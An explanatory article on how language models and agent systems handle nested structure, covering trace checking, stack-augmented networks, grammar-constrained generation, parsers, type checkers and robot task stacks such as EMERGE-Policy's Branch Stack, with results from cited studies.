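If a model writes down its steps, a program can check them one by one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) describes a check for bracket traces that compares each line with the correct one. Language models at the time struggled to find the first wrong line by reading the trace. One prompt for this task in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) has the model run the stack algorithm itself and compare the results, which takes about as much work as solving the problem again.

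### Stacks and checks outside the trace

Other methods hold the nested state in a separate component or check the finished text. Each takes over only part of the work.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Network with an added stack | A memory that works in last-in, first-out order | When to push and pop, and what to store |
| Grammar-constrained generation | The text can always be completed as valid syntax | Which of the valid continuations to write |
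| Parser | Accepted text has matched brackets and valid syntax | The meaning, and repairs to rejected text |
| Type checker | Accepted code combines only compatible types of value | Which of several compatible values is the right one |
| Task stack in agent software | Recorded tasks come back in the right order | What to record, and when a task is finished |

**Added stacks.** Pushing or popping an ordinary stack is all-or-nothing, but neural networks learn through small adjustments. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) describes a stack that avoids this problem. The network gives probabilities for pushing, popping and doing nothing. The software computes the stack that would result from each action and averages the three, using the probabilities as weights. This lets the network learn when to push and pop without anyone labelling the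 right actions.

If the network splits its probability between actions, the stack's contents become a mixture. Suppose the stack holds only a round bracket. The network pushes a square one with probability 0.9, then pops with probability 0.9, each time doing nothing otherwise. The top should be the round bracket again, but it is now 82% round, 9% square and 9% empty. A second kind of stack in the study keeps track of all possible sequences of actions, so it can represent several analyses of a sentence at once.

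DuSell and Cotterell tested whether adding a stack changes which rule a network learns. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both moving the main verb to the front and moving the first verb. The two rules give different results for sentences such as "The salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt". Some networks with stacks clearly tended to move the main verb, which is correct, and transformers with the second kind of stack did best. But the best networks wrote the whole question correctly at most 32% of the time, so adding a stack makes a network more likely to use the rule that respects nesting but doesn't ensure that it will.

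A network can also learn to keep a stack without having one built in. Takashiro and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which updates its state several times per token, on strings of at most 40 tokens with 30 bracket types and a depth limit of five. It stayed about 80% accurate on strings of up to 100,000 tokens, and probes could read all five levels of the stack from its state. A language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, fell to about 50% by 20,480 tokens, a score that a model can get on these strings by storing only the latest short pair.

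**Grammars and parsers.** *Guiding Large Language Models to Generate Computer-Parsable Content* (Wang, 2024) describes grammar-constrained generation, in which a program follows the grammar as the model writes and blocks every token that could not continue a valid text. The model chooses from the rest. After `print(str(str(423`, the program would block `))))`, because only three parentheses are open. It would still allow `))`, since a third parenthesis could follow later. If the model reaches its output limit before closing all three, some parentheses stay open.

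Without constraints, GPT-2 had a 95% error rate on a matching-bracket task once the text passed 36 characters, and Gemma reached the same rate past 282. Across tasks such as writing JSON (a common data format), diagrams and function calls, constraints made models between 1.09 and 11.6 times as accurate. Current models make far fewer syntax errors in common languages, so constraints can help them less there.

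A parser checks the text after the model has written it. Both `f(a, g(b), c)` and `f(a, g(b, c))` have matched brackets, so a parser accepts both, but the first passes `c` to `f` and the second passes it to `g`. A type checker could reject the second if `g` accepts only one value. If the functions accept the arguments in both versions, the right version depends only on what the program is meant to do.

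Scope errors can pass both checks too. In the earlier Python example, every `x` is a whole number, so code that used the wrong one would still have valid types. A proof checker such as Lean's is stricter and rejects any use of a closed assumption, but someone still has to check that the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

**Task stacks.** Agent software can keep the stack for a model, as ReCAP does with unfinished plans. EMERGE-Policy, a robot-control system by Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), uses a "Branch Stack" to recover from failures. A language model divides the task into subgoals, each with a target object, an intended change and a test for completion. If the test fails, the model writes a diagnosis and pushes a recovery subgoal onto the stack. The robot works on the top entry first. Once that succeeds, the software removes it and the robot returns to the interrupted plan. If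 recovery fails several times in a row, the model revises the whole plan.

In one experiment, a robot had to stack paper cups into a pyramid. When the researchers interrupted it and took apart what it had built, it still succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with about 94% under normal conditions. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered scenes and instructions, the full system succeeded in 93.9% of tasks, while the model that controlled the robot's movements succeeded in 82.2% when used alone. But the full system also had extra cameras, more time and separate agents for checking results. Fang and colleagues don't report a test that removed only the stack, so its share of the gain is unknown.

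The Branch Stack preserves the order of recovery tasks, but a separate agent judges from the robot's observations whether each task is complete. If the agent wrongly decides that a fallen cup is back in place, the software removes the recovery task and the robot continues building.
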